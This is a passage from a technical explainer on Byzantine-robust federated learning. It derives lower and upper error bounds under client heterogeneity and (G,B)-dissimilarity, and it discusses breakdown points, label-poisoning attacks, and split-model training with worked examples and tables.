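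- The $z$ group is honest, and the $f$ Byzantine clients sit in the larger group and copy its gradients. The honest clients are then the $f$ clients of the $z$ group and $n-2f$ others, and their average loss is lowest at $\frac{f}{n-f}z$.

Every client gives the same reply to every $\theta$ in both cases, so any algorithm ends at the same parameters in both. The two optima are $\frac{f}{n-f}\|z\|$ apart. Wherever the server stops, it is at least half that distance from one of them. In both cases the honest gradient is $\theta$ minus the optimum, so its length equals the distance to the optimum, and in at least one case

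$$\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{H}}(\theta)\|^2\ \ge\ \frac14\left(\frac{f}{n-f}\right)^2\|z\|^2 .$$

If the $z$ group is Byzantine, the honest gradients are identical and their dissimilarity is zero. If it is honest, a share $\frac{f}{n-f}$ of the honest gradients equals $\theta-z$ and the rest equal $\theta$, so the dissimilarity is the variance of a two-valued quantity:

$$G^2=\frac{f}{n-f}\cdot\frac{n-2f}{n-f}\,\|z\|^2 .$$

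Solving for $\|z\|^2$ and inserting the result gives

$$\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{H}}(\theta)\|^2\ \ge\ \frac14\cdot\frac{f}{n-2f}\,G^2 .$$

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, obtain this bound as a special case of one that also covers $(G,B)$-dissimilarity.

With ten clients, two of them Byzantine, and $z=1$, the optimum is $2/8=0.25$ if the $z$ group is honest, and $G^2=0.25\times0.75=0.1875$. The bound is $\tfrac14\times\tfrac26\times0.1875\approx0.0156$, which is the square of 0.125, half the distance between the two possible optima. The table shows the squared honest gradient at four possible stopping points.

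| Stopping point | $z$ group honest | $z$ group Byzantine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (median, trimmed mean) | 0.0625 | 0 |
| 0.125 (midpoint) | 0.0156 | 0.0156 |
| 0.2 (plain average) | 0.0025 | 0.04 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.0625 |

Choosing at random does not help the server. For any $\theta$, the squared distances from $\theta$ to the two optima sum to at least half the squared distance between the optima. The same inequality holds in expectation when $\theta$ is random, so one of the two expected errors is still at least as large as the bound.

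Each loss in this example is a parabola with a second derivative of 1 everywhere, so $L=1$. The losses are convex, and the gradients contain no noise. Even a server that knew every client's gradient at every point could not tell which clients are honest, so a stronger smoothness assumption cannot lower the error floor.

The curvature does affect the excess loss. If all the losses are multiplied by $a$ and $z$ is rescaled to keep $G^2$ the same, the gradient floor does not change, but the excess loss is the squared gradient divided by $2a$. In the example, it is at least 0.0078 for $a=1$ and 0.078 for $a=0.1$.

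### The general theorem and the matching guarantee

Karimireddy and colleagues proved an earlier lower bound in their bucketing paper. For any algorithm, there are $n$ smooth, strongly convex loss functions for which the expected squared gradient norm at the algorithm's output is at least of order $\delta G^2$, where $\delta=f/n$ is the Byzantine fraction. At least $(1-\delta)n$ of these functions belong to honest clients, and the dissimilarity among those clients' functions is at most $G^2$.

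Their proof uses the same idea with a slightly different pair of cases. All $n$ clients are honest in one case, and the unusual clients are Byzantine in the other. This gives a constant of $\delta/4$ instead of $\frac{f}{4(n-2f)}$. The two constants are close when few clients are Byzantine but far apart when almost half are. With 8 Byzantine clients out of 17, the bounds are $0.12\,G^2$ and $2\,G^2$.

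The guarantee from the same paper has a floor of the same order. Suppose clients send momentum and the server uses a rule that satisfies the paper's robustness definition with constant $c$. Then the average squared gradient over $T$ rounds is at most of order

$$c\,\delta\,G^2+\sigma\sqrt{\frac{L F_0}{T}\Big(c\,\delta+\frac1n\Big)}+\frac{L F_0}{T},$$

where $F_0$ is the excess loss at the start. The last two terms shrink as $T$ grows and the first does not. For full gradients and a step size of $1/L$, Allouah and colleagues give explicit constants. With $B=0$, they prove that the squared honest gradient, averaged over the $T$ rounds, is at most

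$$\kappa\,G^2+\frac{2L F_0}{T}.$$

The trimmed mean has $\kappa=\frac{f}{n-2f}$, so its guaranteed floor is four times the lower bound. The example shows that no rule with a finite $\kappa$ can have a lower worst-case floor. Such a rule must return any vector that $n-f$ clients agree on, so in the example it leads training to 0. If the $z$ group is honest, the squared gradient there is exactly $\frac{f}{n-2f}G^2$, or 0.0625, which equals the trimmed mean's guaranteed floor.

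A rule with a larger $\kappa$ has a higher error floor. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (Ruan, Wang and Liu, 2026) proves matching upper and lower bounds for training with such rules on mini-batches. For $B=0$, the floor is of order $\kappa\sigma^2+\kappa G^2$ if clients send plain gradients and $\kappa G^2$ if they send momentum, so momentum removes only the noise term, $\kappa\sigma^2$.

### More data per client

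Clients could also collect more data. *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the effect of doing so in linear regression. Each honest client $i$ has its own true parameters $\theta_i^\star$, and its labels are $\theta_i^\star X$ plus noise, where the features $X$ are uncorrelated and have unit variance. Each client draws $\tau$ new examples in every round.

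Instead of assuming a value for $G^2$, Toso and colleagues derive the differences between honest gradients from this model. Let $\Gamma$ be the average squared distance between the true parameters of two honest clients. Once $\tau$ is large enough, their bound on the average squared gradient has three parts, up to constants:

- a term for the starting point, which shrinks as $1/T$;
- $\Gamma$ multiplied by $\kappa$ plus a term that shrinks as $1/\tau$;
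- a term for label noise, which also shrinks as $1/\tau$.

With unlimited rounds and unlimited data, the error term $\kappa\,\Gamma$ remains. It is not just a weakness of the proof, because the two-group example can occur in this model. With unlimited data, a client's loss is $\|\theta-\theta_i^\star\|^2$ plus a constant. The squared distance is twice the loss in the two-group example, so clients whose true parameters are 0 and $z$ reproduce the example.

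### When honest clients share an optimum

The lower bound depends on honest clients' losses being lowest at different parameters. $G^2$ limits the dissimilarity between their gradients at every $\theta$, but only the dissimilarity that remains at the end of training determines the lower bound. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) therefore relates $G^2$ to the differences between honest gradients at the optimum.

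Allouah and colleagues make this precise for convex client losses whose average satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires the squared gradient to be at least $2\mu$ times the excess loss. If $\kappa$ is small enough, the floor on the excess loss is at most

$$\frac{3\kappa}{\mu}\cdot\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{H}}\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_i(\theta_*)\|^2 ,$$

where $\theta_*$ is the honest optimum. They compared this bound with training on a small least-squares problem with 20 honest clients and between 1 and 19 Byzantine ones. The predicted and measured errors rose in a similar way, but the prediction was too high by a large factor. Once more than a quarter of the clients were Byzantine, it exceeded the loss at the start of training.

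This floor is zero if every honest gradient is zero at $\theta_*$, which can happen even when the clients' losses differ. In the earlier example, the losses $\theta^2/2$ and $3\theta^2/2$ have gradients $\theta$ and $3\theta$, which are both zero at $\theta=0$. The mean gradient is $2\theta$ and the variance is $\theta^2$, so a rule with $\kappa=0.1$ can miss the mean by at most $0.32\,|\theta|$. Every step therefore still moves towards zero, and the possible error shrinks along with the gradient.

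Karimireddy and colleagues turned this into a theorem. They replace the fixed bound $G^2$ on the differences between the honest gradients $g_i$ and their mean $\bar g$ with a multiple of $\|\bar g\|^2$:

$$\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{H}}\|g_i-\bar g\|^2\le B^2\,\|\bar g\|^2\quad\text{for all }\theta .$$

If $B^2<\frac{1}{60c\delta}$, the average squared gradient over $T$ rounds is at most of order

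$$\frac{1}{1-60c\delta B^2}\left(\sigma\sqrt{\frac{L F_0}{T}\Big(c\delta+\frac1n\Big)}+\frac{L F_0}{T}\right),$$

which goes to zero. The aggregation rule has to become more accurate by itself as the honest vectors move closer together. Centered clipping with a fixed radius does not do this, because each Byzantine client can shift the result by the same amount however well the honest clients agree.

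The assumption is plausible for overparameterised models, which have enough parameters to fit every client's data at once. When the model fits every example, no client's loss can fall further, so every client's gradient is zero. Karimireddy and colleagues consider this typical of realistic deep learning.

Removing the error requires a small $B^2$ as well as a shared optimum. An $(f,\kappa)$-robust rule meets the bucketing paper's definition with $c\delta=\kappa/2$, so the condition becomes $B^2<\frac{1}{30\kappa}$. With the trimmed mean and 17 clients, $B^2$ must be below 0.5 for one Byzantine client and below 0.075 for four.

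Label skew can easily exceed these limits. Suppose that at some point in training the gradients of ten equally common classes have equal lengths and are at right angles to each other. The between-class variance $V$ is then nine times the squared length of their mean. By the formula for Dirichlet splits, the average dissimilarity divided by the squared length of the mean gradient is about 4.5 for a symmetric $\alpha$ of 0.1, 0.82 for 1 and 0.09 for 10. The bound must hold at every $\theta$, so $B^2$ must be at least this large. With four Byzantine clients out of 17, all three splits fail the condition. With one Byzantine client, only the split with $\alpha=10$ passes.

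Clients with entirely separate data do worse. If $h$ honest clients send orthogonal gradients of equal length, $B^2$ must be at least $h-1$, and the condition then fails for any number of clients, even if only one is Byzantine. A larger model does not help either if two hospitals would diagnose the same image differently, because no parameters can fit both diagnoses.

The experimental evidence comes from MNIST, on which Karimireddy and colleagues trained networks of different widths for 3,000 steps with 20 clients, three of them Byzantine. Wider networks reached a lower training loss and had a smaller measured $B^2$, which supports the idea that larger models bring honest clients closer to agreement. But MNIST is easy to fit, and a ratio measured along one training path can only underestimate a constant that has to hold at every $\theta$.

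An appendix to the same paper presents the condition on $B^2$ as a minor restriction, because one can choose a smaller $B^2$ and compensate with a larger $G^2$. The theorem then applies to more problems, but the larger $G^2$ brings back the error floor of order $\delta G^2$.

### When attackers can only change labels

In the two-group example, plain averaging has a smaller worst-case error than the trimmed mean, 0.04 against 0.0625. Averaging is unsafe in general because Byzantine clients can send enormous vectors, but some attackers cannot. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a spam filter trained on users' mail, where hostile users mark spam as harmless. These users' clients run the training software correctly, so they send correctly computed gradients for the wrong labels.

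Peng and colleagues assume a smooth honest loss and bounded noise within each client, as other proofs do. They measure how much honest clients differ by $\xi$, the largest distance from any honest gradient to the mean of the honest gradients. They also assume that every poisoned gradient is within $A$ of that mean, which an ordinary Byzantine client could violate.

With a plain average, the server computes $(1-\delta)\bar g+\delta\tilde g$, where $\bar g$ is the mean of the honest gradients and $\tilde g$ is the mean of the poisoned ones. Its error relative to $\bar g$ is $\delta(\tilde g-\bar g)$, and the squared error is at most $\delta^2A^2$. In the example, $\delta=0.2$ and $A=1$, which gives the 0.04 in the table. Peng and colleagues prove that the error floor after training with momentum is also of order $\delta^2A^2$, for any fraction of poisoned clients.

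They then prove that the floor is at least of order $\delta^2\min(A^2,\xi^2)$ for every algorithm whose output does not depend on which clients are poisoned. The proof uses two cases that the server cannot distinguish, as before, but the attackers only swap one label for another. (The factor is $\delta^2$ here and $\delta$ in the earlier bounds because $\xi$ measures the largest distance and $G^2$ the average squared one. If a small share $\delta$ of clients is far from the rest, $G^2$ is about $\delta\,\xi^2$.)

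When $A$ is at most of the same order as $\xi$, plain averaging therefore has the best possible order of error. Peng and colleagues show that this condition holds for softmax regression, a one-layer classifier, if each honest client holds a class of its own. The gradient for one example is its feature vector multiplied by the errors in the predicted probabilities. Each error lies between −1 and 1 whatever the label, so a false label cannot make the gradient much longer. The gradients of honest clients with different classes are then about as far apart as a poisoned client's gradient is from the honest mean.

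The floors in this case have these orders:

| Rule | Error floor |
|---|---|
| Plain average | $\delta^2\xi^2$ |
| Trimmed mean | $\delta^2\xi^2/(1-2\delta)^2$ |
| FABA | $\delta^2\xi^2/(1-3\delta)^2$ |
| Centered clipping | $\delta\,\xi^2$ |

FABA repeatedly discards the vector farthest from the mean. The entries for the robust rules are upper bounds, so they do not prove that these rules do worse. The bound for the trimmed mean also leaves out a factor that can be as large as the number of honest clients.

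Peng and colleagues tested the theory with ten clients, one of them poisoned. When each honest client held a single class, averaging was the most accurate rule on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. When all clients had the same class mix, averaging was clearly the worst rule for softmax regression on MNIST. This fits the theory, because $\xi$ is small in that case and $A$ is not.

They also trained a small network on MNIST, varying the skew and the share of the poisoned client's labels that were flipped. A flipped label $b$ became $9-b$. LFighter, in the last column, is a defence designed for this kind of attack. It clusters the clients' gradients and discards the small, dense cluster.

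| Dirichlet $\alpha$ | Labels flipped | Plain average | Trimmed mean | Centered clipping | FABA | LFighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 94.24% | 92.73% | 94.01% | 94.14% | 94.33% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 93.72% | 88.91% | 92.26% | 89.96% | 93.77% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 83.27% | 80.54% | 83.05% | 94.26% | 94.49% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 94.56% | 80.08% | 91.64% | 86.78% | 86.81% |
| 0.01 | 60% | 93.56% | 77.08% | 90.39% | 86.01% | 83.99% |
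| 0.01 | 100% | 85.05% | 72.58% | 82.78% | 77.31% | 81.62% |

At $\alpha=0.01$, averaging was the best rule at every flipping rate. Most of its lead existed even with no flipped labels, when the trimmed mean lost more than 14 points just by discarding honest clients. But at $\alpha=0.1$ with all labels flipped, averaging was 11 points behind FABA and LFighter. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns the order of the worst-case error and requires more skew.

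A careful attacker can do more harm than one who swaps digits by a fixed rule. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) describes an attack that chooses labels to harm a plain average and meaningfully degrades the model. The same labels also worked against the median and the trimmed mean. *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2026) extends the case for averaging to networks where clients exchange updates without a server.

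All of these results depend on attackers being unable to change the update directly. Someone who controls a phone or a hospital server can usually change the training software as well as the labels, and a single such client can ruin a plain average.

### Sharing only part of the model

Another way around the lower bound is to stop looking for one model that suits everyone. Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning*, split the model in two. All clients share a representation, which turns an input into a list of features, and each client has its own head, a linear layer that turns the features into a prediction. Each round has three steps:

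1. Every client fits its own head to a batch of its data, using the current representation.
2. It computes the gradient of its loss with respect to the representation on a separate batch, and sends the momentum of these gradients.
3. The server combines the momentum vectors with a robust rule and updates the representation.

The heads stay on the clients, so the server does not have to reconcile them. The proof assumes that there is one true representation that lets every honest client fit its own data, apart from label noise, by choosing the right head. At that representation, each honest client's gradient is zero on average. The honest clients therefore share an optimum in the part of the model that the server aggregates, even if their heads differ completely.

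The resulting bound on the squared gradient of the representation has no term for lasting differences between clients, and the rest of the bound shrinks with more rounds or more data per client. The guarantee requires that training start close to the true representation, that each client fit its head exactly in every round, and that $\kappa$ be below a threshold that depends on the problem. Toso and colleagues leave open whether the limit on $\kappa$ is necessary.

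Their experiments used 50 honest and five Byzantine clients in each round, and the server applied nearest neighbour mixing followed by Krum or the trimmed mean. On CIFAR-10, each client held two of the ten classes. Under the mimic attack, a single shared model reached 46% to 47% accuracy, while the split model reached about 88.5%. Across both rules and both attacks (mimic and A Little Is Enough), the split model outperformed the shared one by 38 to 42 points on CIFAR-10 and by 19 to 22 points on FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters.

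The CIFAR-10 figures exaggerate the improvement because they average each client's accuracy on its own data. A personal head only has to tell two classes apart, and guessing between them would score about 50%, more than the shared model achieved. A regression test on exam scores from 139 schools avoids this problem. In that test, the split model reduced the squared error by 3.5% to 17.7%, depending on the rule and the attack.

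In the split model, each hospital fits its own head, so one whose patients are unlike the others' keeps its influence over its own predictions. But that head learns only from the hospital's own patients. If the hospital has never seen a case of a rare disease, the shared features may help its head learn to recognise one later, but the head cannot learn to diagnose the disease now from other hospitals' cases, as a single shared model could.

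## Why the tolerable fraction of bad clients falls below one half

If a constant $G^2$ bounds the dissimilarity of honest gradients everywhere, the unavoidable error from the previous section, $\frac{f}{4(n-2f)}G^2$, stays finite as long as fewer than half of the clients are Byzantine. But many ordinary losses have no such bound. A looser condition covers them by allowing the curvature of the loss to differ between honest clients, and these differences lower the breakdown point below one half.

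### Least squares has no fixed bound

Allouah and colleagues give an example in which no finite $G^2$ bounds the dissimilarity between honest clients. Two honest clients train a model that predicts a number $y$ from a feature $x$ as $\theta x$, with a single parameter $\theta$ and loss $\tfrac12(\theta x-y)^2$. One client holds the data point $x=1$, $y=0$, and the other holds $x=0$, $y=1$. Their gradients are $\theta$ and 0, because $\theta$ doesn't affect the prediction for $x=0$. The mean gradient is $\theta/2$ and each client's gradient is $|\theta|/2$ away from it, so the dissimilarity is $\theta^2/4$, which grows without limit as $\theta$ moves away from zero.

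The squared honest gradient is also $\theta^2/4$, so the two grow together. $(G,B)$-dissimilarity allows for this by adding a multiple of the squared honest gradient to the bound:

$$\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{H}}\|g_i-\bar g\|^2\le G^2+B^2\,\|\bar g\|^2\quad\text{for all }\theta .$$

As before, $g_i$ is client $i$'s gradient at $\theta$ and $\bar g$ is the honest mean gradient. The two clients satisfy the condition with $G=0$ and $B=1$.

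At the optimum of the honest loss, the last term is zero, so $G^2$ must be at least the variance of the honest gradients there. Ruan and colleagues interpret $G$ as the discrepancy between the clients' optima and $B$ as the difference in scale between their gradients. In one dimension, if every honest client has a loss of the form $a_i\theta^2/2$, then $G=0$ and $B^2$ is the variance of the curvatures $a_i$ divided by the square of their mean.

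### Two against two

Allouah and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee any finite error once

$$\frac fn\ge\frac{1}{2+B^2}.$$

The limit on the fraction of bad clients is one half for $B=0$, one third for $B^2=1$ and one quarter for $B^2=2$. The proof uses clients whose losses differ in curvature as well as in optimum, and an extreme case of the same construction shows why the limit falls.

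Suppose ten hospitals train a parameter that matters only for patients with a rare disease. Two hospitals send gradients of a loss that is lowest at $\theta=z$, and two others send gradients of an equally curved loss that is lowest at $\theta=0$. The other six have no such patients, so their loss is flat in this parameter and their gradients are always zero. Even if the server is told that two hospitals are Byzantine, it cannot tell which pair, because the six zero gradients are consistent with either pair being honest. Since $z$ can be any number, the server's error can be arbitrarily large.

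With $n$ clients, $f$ have curvature $a$ around $z$, $f$ have curvature $a$ around 0, and $n-2f$ are flat. Whichever group is Byzantine, a share $p=\frac{f}{n-f}$ of the honest clients has curvature $a$ and the rest have none. The variance of the curvatures is $p(1-p)a^2$ and their squared mean is $p^2a^2$, so

$$B^2=\frac{1-p}{p}=\frac{n-2f}{f},\qquad\text{which is the same as}\qquad \frac fn=\frac{1}{2+B^2}.$$

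In the hospital example, $B^2=3$ and two of the ten clients are bad, which is exactly one fifth. Since $G=0$ and the honest loss is a parabola with positive curvature in both cases, neither noise nor a lack of smoothness causes the failure.

This example works only if $z$ can be arbitrarily far away. When training starts at zero, a client with curvature $a$ and optimum $z$ sends a gradient of length $a|z|$, so a bound on the honest gradients at the starting point also limits $z$. This is how the theorem in *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning* can keep the error finite near the breakdown point.

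### The error below the breakdown point

For smaller fractions of Byzantine clients, Allouah and colleagues prove that the error of any algorithm is at least

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{H}}(\hat\theta)-\min\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{H}}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\,G^2,\qquad \|\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{H}}(\hat\theta)\|^2\ \ge\ \frac14\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\,G^2$$

in the worst case, where $\hat\theta$ is the output and $\mu$ is the smallest curvature of the honest loss. The flat clients now have a small positive curvature. $B$ limits how much the curvatures may differ, and $G$ limits the distance $z$.

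For ten clients, two of them Byzantine, with $B^2=2$, $G=1$ and $\mu=1$, the proof gives these losses:

| Clients | Loss | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $\tfrac32\left(\theta-\tfrac43\right)^2$ | $3\theta-4$ |
| 6 | $\tfrac16\theta^2$ | $\tfrac13\theta$ |
| 2 | $\tfrac32\theta^2$ | $3\theta$ |

If the two clients in the last row are Byzantine, the honest gradient is $\theta-1$ and the optimum is 1. If the two in the first row are Byzantine, the honest gradient is $\theta$ and the optimum is 0. The best compromise is $\theta=\tfrac12$, where the squared gradient is 0.25 in both cases, which matches the formula. For clients with equal curvature ($B=0$), the bound would be 0.083. It rises to 2.5 at $B^2=2.9$ and becomes infinite at $B^2=3$.

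A server that uses the trimmed mean does not reach the compromise. For $\theta$ between 0 and 1.5, the two clients in the first row send the smallest gradients and the two in the last row send the largest, so the rule discards all four and averages the other six, which moves $\theta$ to 0. If the optimum is 1, the squared honest gradient at $\theta=0$ is 1, four times the lower bound. If the optimum is 0, training still reaches it, but the steps are only a third as long as they would be with the honest gradient, because the server uses $\theta/3$ instead of $\theta$.

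Both effects appear in the convergence guarantee of Allouah and colleagues for full gradients, a step size of $1/L$ and a rule with coefficient $\kappa$. If $\kappa B^2<1$, the error floor is

$$\frac{\kappa G^2}{1-\kappa B^2},$$

and the shrinking term is larger by the factor $1/(1-\kappa B^2)$. In the example $\kappa=\tfrac13$, which gives a floor of 1 and a slowdown by a factor of 3. The researchers also saw slower training in their experiments, but they leave open whether every robust algorithm must be slower.

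### Which rules reach the limit

When $G=0$, the squared error of the aggregate is at most $\kappa B^2$ times the squared norm of the honest gradient, so the condition $\kappa B^2<1$ keeps the error smaller than any nonzero gradient. If $\kappa B^2$ reaches 1, the error can be as large as the gradient, so the rule may return zero and training may stop anywhere. In the hospital example with flat clients, the trimmed mean returns zero for every $\theta$ between 0 and $z$.

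No rule has a $\kappa$ below $\frac{f}{n-2f}$. With this value, $\kappa B^2<1$ becomes $f/n<1/(2+B^2)$, so a rule with this $\kappa$ would tolerate every fraction of bad clients below the breakdown point. Allouah and colleagues did not know of such a rule, but by the exact calculation given earlier, the standard trimmed mean has this $\kappa$.

Other rules have lower limits. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* gives $\kappa=\frac{2f}{n-3f}$ for the Huber estimator, which is related to centered clipping, so the guarantee requires $f/n<1/(3+2B^2)$. At $B^2=2$, the limit is one seventh instead of one quarter. For Krum and the medians, $\kappa$ can be 1/3 or more with a single Byzantine client, so when $B^2\ge3$ their guarantee can fail however many honest clients there are. Nearest neighbour mixing (NNM) restores the guarantee for small Byzantine fractions because it makes $\kappa$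 shrink with $f/n$.

Ruan and colleagues proved that a floor of order $\kappa G^2/(1-\kappa B^2)$ is unavoidable for training with a general rule of coefficient $\kappa$, with or without client momentum, so a better analysis of the same rules could not remove it. Without momentum, mini-batch noise adds a floor of order $\kappa\sigma^2/(1-\kappa B^2)$. Differences in curvature therefore also amplify noise. When $\kappa B^2=2/3$, both floors are three times as high as with $B=0$.

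### From curvature to a value of B

For convex losses, $B$ can be bounded using the smoothness constants. Let client $i$'s loss be $L_i$-smooth, let $L_{\max}$ be the largest of these constants, and let the honest loss satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition with constant $\mu$. For a parabola, $\mu$ is the curvature in its flattest direction. Allouah and colleagues show that $(G,B)$-dissimilarity then holds with

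$$B^2=\frac{2L_{\max}}{\mu}-1,\qquad G^2=\frac{2}{n-f}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{H}}\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_i(\theta_*)\|^2,$$

where $\theta_*$ is the honest optimum. The proof has four steps:

1. The dissimilarity equals the average squared length of the honest gradients minus the squared length of their mean. The subtraction produces the −1.
2. Each client's gradient is its gradient at $\theta_*$ plus the change between $\theta_*$ and $\theta$. Its squared length is at most twice the sum of the two squared lengths, and the part at $\theta_*$ becomes $G^2$.
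3. For a smooth convex loss, the squared change is at most $2L_i$ times the amount by which the loss at $\theta$ exceeds its tangent at $\theta_*$. The slopes of the tangents average to zero over the honest clients, so the average squared change is at most $2L_{\max}$ times the excess honest loss.
4. By the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, the excess honest loss is at most $\frac{1}{2\mu}\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{H}}(\theta)\|^2$. The average squared change is therefore at most $\frac{L_{\max}}{\mu}\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{H}}(\theta)\|^2$, and step 2 doubles it.

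If $L_{\max}/\mu=10$, a modest ratio, then $B^2=19$ and the breakdown point is $1/21$, or about 4.8%. The guarantee therefore holds when one of 22 clients is Byzantine, but not when one of 20 is.

A $B^2$ of 19 is sufficient for every problem with this ratio, but the true $B^2$ can be much smaller. If all honest clients have the loss $5\theta_1^2+\tfrac12\theta_2^2$, the ratio is 10 but their gradients never differ, so $B=0$. If the clients' losses differ but share an optimum, step 2 needs no factor of 2, and $B^2$ is at most $L_{\max}/\mu-1=9$. It reaches 9 when a tenth of the honest clients have all the curvature. In the two-client example, $L_{\max}=1$ and $\mu=\tfrac12$, so the formula with the factor of 2 gives $B^2=3$ and a breakdown point of one fifth, while the true values are 1 and one third.

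*From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* gives a slightly lower worst-case value for $B^2$, $2(L/\mu-1)$, and also bounds $B^2$ by how much the clients' second-derivative matrices differ. The second bound is closer to the real cause, because if all honest clients have quadratic losses with the same matrix, their gradients differ only by constants and $B=0$, however large $L/\mu$ is.

Faster training methods tolerate a smaller fraction of Byzantine clients in the worst case. According to the same paper, plain gradient descent tolerates a fraction on the order of $\mu/L$. The paper's accelerated method needs a number of rounds proportional to $\sqrt{L/\mu}$ instead of $L/\mu$, but it tolerates a fraction on the order of $(\mu/L)^{1.5}$. An earlier accelerated method tolerated only a fraction on the order of $(\mu/L)^{2.5}$. For $L/\mu=100$, these fractions are one in 100, one in 1,000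 and one in 100,000, up to constant factors.

### Failures at about one quarter

Allouah and colleagues looked for the lower breakdown point in an experiment. They trained a logistic regression model on a tenth of MNIST for 500 steps, with ten honest clients that each held images of a single digit and one to nine Byzantine clients that sent reversed gradients. The server applied NNM followed by either Krum, the trimmed mean, the coordinate-wise median or the geometric median.

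All four combinations failed once more than a quarter of the clients were Byzantine, though according to the appendix they failed before one quarter. The possible fractions nearest to one quarter were 3 of 13 clients (23%) and 4 of 14 (29%). A breakdown point between these two corresponds to a $B^2$ between 1.5 and 2.3, and a breakdown point of one quarter corresponds to $B^2=2$.

This agreement is weak evidence for the formula, because nobody measured $B$ independently. If ten honest clients sent gradients of equal length at right angles to each other, $B^2$ would be at least 9, and a single Byzantine client among eleven would reach the limit. The experiment used only one attack, and a stronger one might have succeeded earlier. The aggregation rules may also have caused the failures, since NNM does not give them the best possible $\kappa$.

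Later tests support both concerns. In the *Adaptive Gradient Clipping* experiments where each honest client held data for only one digit, a single Byzantine client among eleven broke rules with NNM. Adaptive clipping prevented the collapse, so the failure was not a fundamental limit. The 2026 tests by Wang and colleagues are also consistent with the tolerable fraction falling as skew increases, but failure does not occur at a single fraction.

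Allouah and colleagues also estimated $G$ and $B$ for the MNIST model. They found the honest optimum by training without Byzantine clients, picked a starting point very far from it, and measured the gradients at 101 points on the line between the two. The error bound based on the best pair $(G,B)$ was far smaller than the one based on $G$ alone, which was too large to be useful. However, they tried only values of $B^2$ up to $(n-2f)/f$, the largest for which the bound can be finite, and kept the pair that gave the smallest bound, so the procedure cannot locate the breakdown point. Points on one line can also miss the places where honest gradients differ most.

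Least-squares regression allows a closer comparison, because $\mu$, $L$ and the optimum can be calculated exactly. In the test with 20 honest clients described in the previous section, each client held one data point and training ran for 40,000 steps. The bound became uninformative once there were seven Byzantine clients (26% of all clients). Allouah and colleagues consider this an artefact of the loose constants in the proof.

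Another, more basic reason to distrust the prediction there is that the bound can apply only if $f/n\le\tfrac14$, whatever the data. It requires $\kappa\left(\frac{3L_{\max}}{\mu}-1\right)\le1$, where $L_{\max}$ is at least $\mu$ and $\kappa$ is at least $\frac{f}{n-2f}$. The researchers also used the largest $\kappa$ they observed under four attacks, which can be smaller than the worst case, so their curve is an estimate rather than a guarantee.

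In a smaller version of the same task, with seven honest and three Byzantine clients, training still worked under all four attacks. With 30% Byzantine clients, the theorem applies only if $B^2$ is below 4/3. The formula gives such a value only if $L_{\max}/\mu$ is below 7/6, which is unlikely when each client holds a single, different data point. Training can therefore succeed well outside the range guaranteed using the worst-case value of $B$.

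### When more data removes B

In September 2026, Toso and colleagues argued that $B$ should not be an arbitrary constant in regression. For this they assume, as in their linear model from the previous section, that every honest client's features are uncorrelated and have unit variance (more exactly, that the average of $XX^\top$ is the identity matrix).

With unlimited data, the gradient of a client with true parameters $\theta_i^\star$ is $2(\theta-\theta_i^\star)$. The difference between two clients' gradients then depends only on their true parameters and not on $\theta$, so $B=0$. With $\tau$ new examples per round, the gradient is

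$$2(\theta-\theta_i^\star)\,\widehat\Sigma_i-\xi_i ,$$

where $\widehat\Sigma_i$ is the average of $XX^\top$ over the client's batch and $\xi_i$ comes from label noise. $\widehat\Sigma_i$ differs from the identity by chance, which gives the clients slightly different curvatures. The deviation is of order $1/\sqrt\tau$, so $B^2$ is of order $1/\tau$.

A single feature $x$ distributed uniformly between $-\sqrt3$ and $\sqrt3$ has unit variance, and the average of $x^2$ over a batch of $\tau$ examples has variance $0.8/\tau$. With many honest clients, $B^2$ is therefore about 0.8 when each client uses one example per round and 0.008 when each uses 100. The larger batch raises the breakdown point from 36% to 49.8%.

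The condition $\kappa B^2<1$ thus becomes a minimum batch size. Up to a constant, Toso and colleagues require

$$\tau\ \ge\ (R^2+1)^2\,\max\!\left(1,\ \kappa+\frac{1}{n-f}\right)\log\frac{2(n-f)T(d+q)}{\delta},$$

where $R$ is the maximum length of a feature vector, $d$ the number of features, $q$ the number of outputs, $T$ the number of rounds and $\delta$ the allowed probability that the guarantee fails. A rule with a larger $\kappa$ needs more data, but any fixed $\kappa$ will do. The server still needs an honest majority, and the floor $\kappa\,\Gamma$ from differences between the true parameters remains.

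This result is consistent with the breakdown point of $1/(2+B^2)$, which is the limit for the class of all losses that satisfy $(G,B)$-dissimilarity, because Toso and colleagues study a smaller class, in which honest clients have equal curvature apart from sampling error. The ten-client example above is outside this smaller class because its honest curvatures are 3 and 1/3.

The data requirement can be large. A vector of $d$ features with unit variance has an average squared length of $d$, so $R^2$ is at least $d$ and the required batch grows at least as fast as $d^2$. The factor $(R^2+1)^2$ is at least 121 for ten features and more than 10,000 for 100, before including the logarithm and the constant. Each client must also draw a new batch every round, so 1,000 rounds of 500 examples require half a million examples per client. Hospitals normally reuse the same records, but Toso and colleagues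 leave fixed datasets to future work.

They extend the result to nonlinear regression, where client $i$'s labels are $h_{\theta_i^\star}(X)$ plus noise for some function $h$, such as a neural network. $B^2$ again falls as $1/\tau$, and the minimum batch is of the order of

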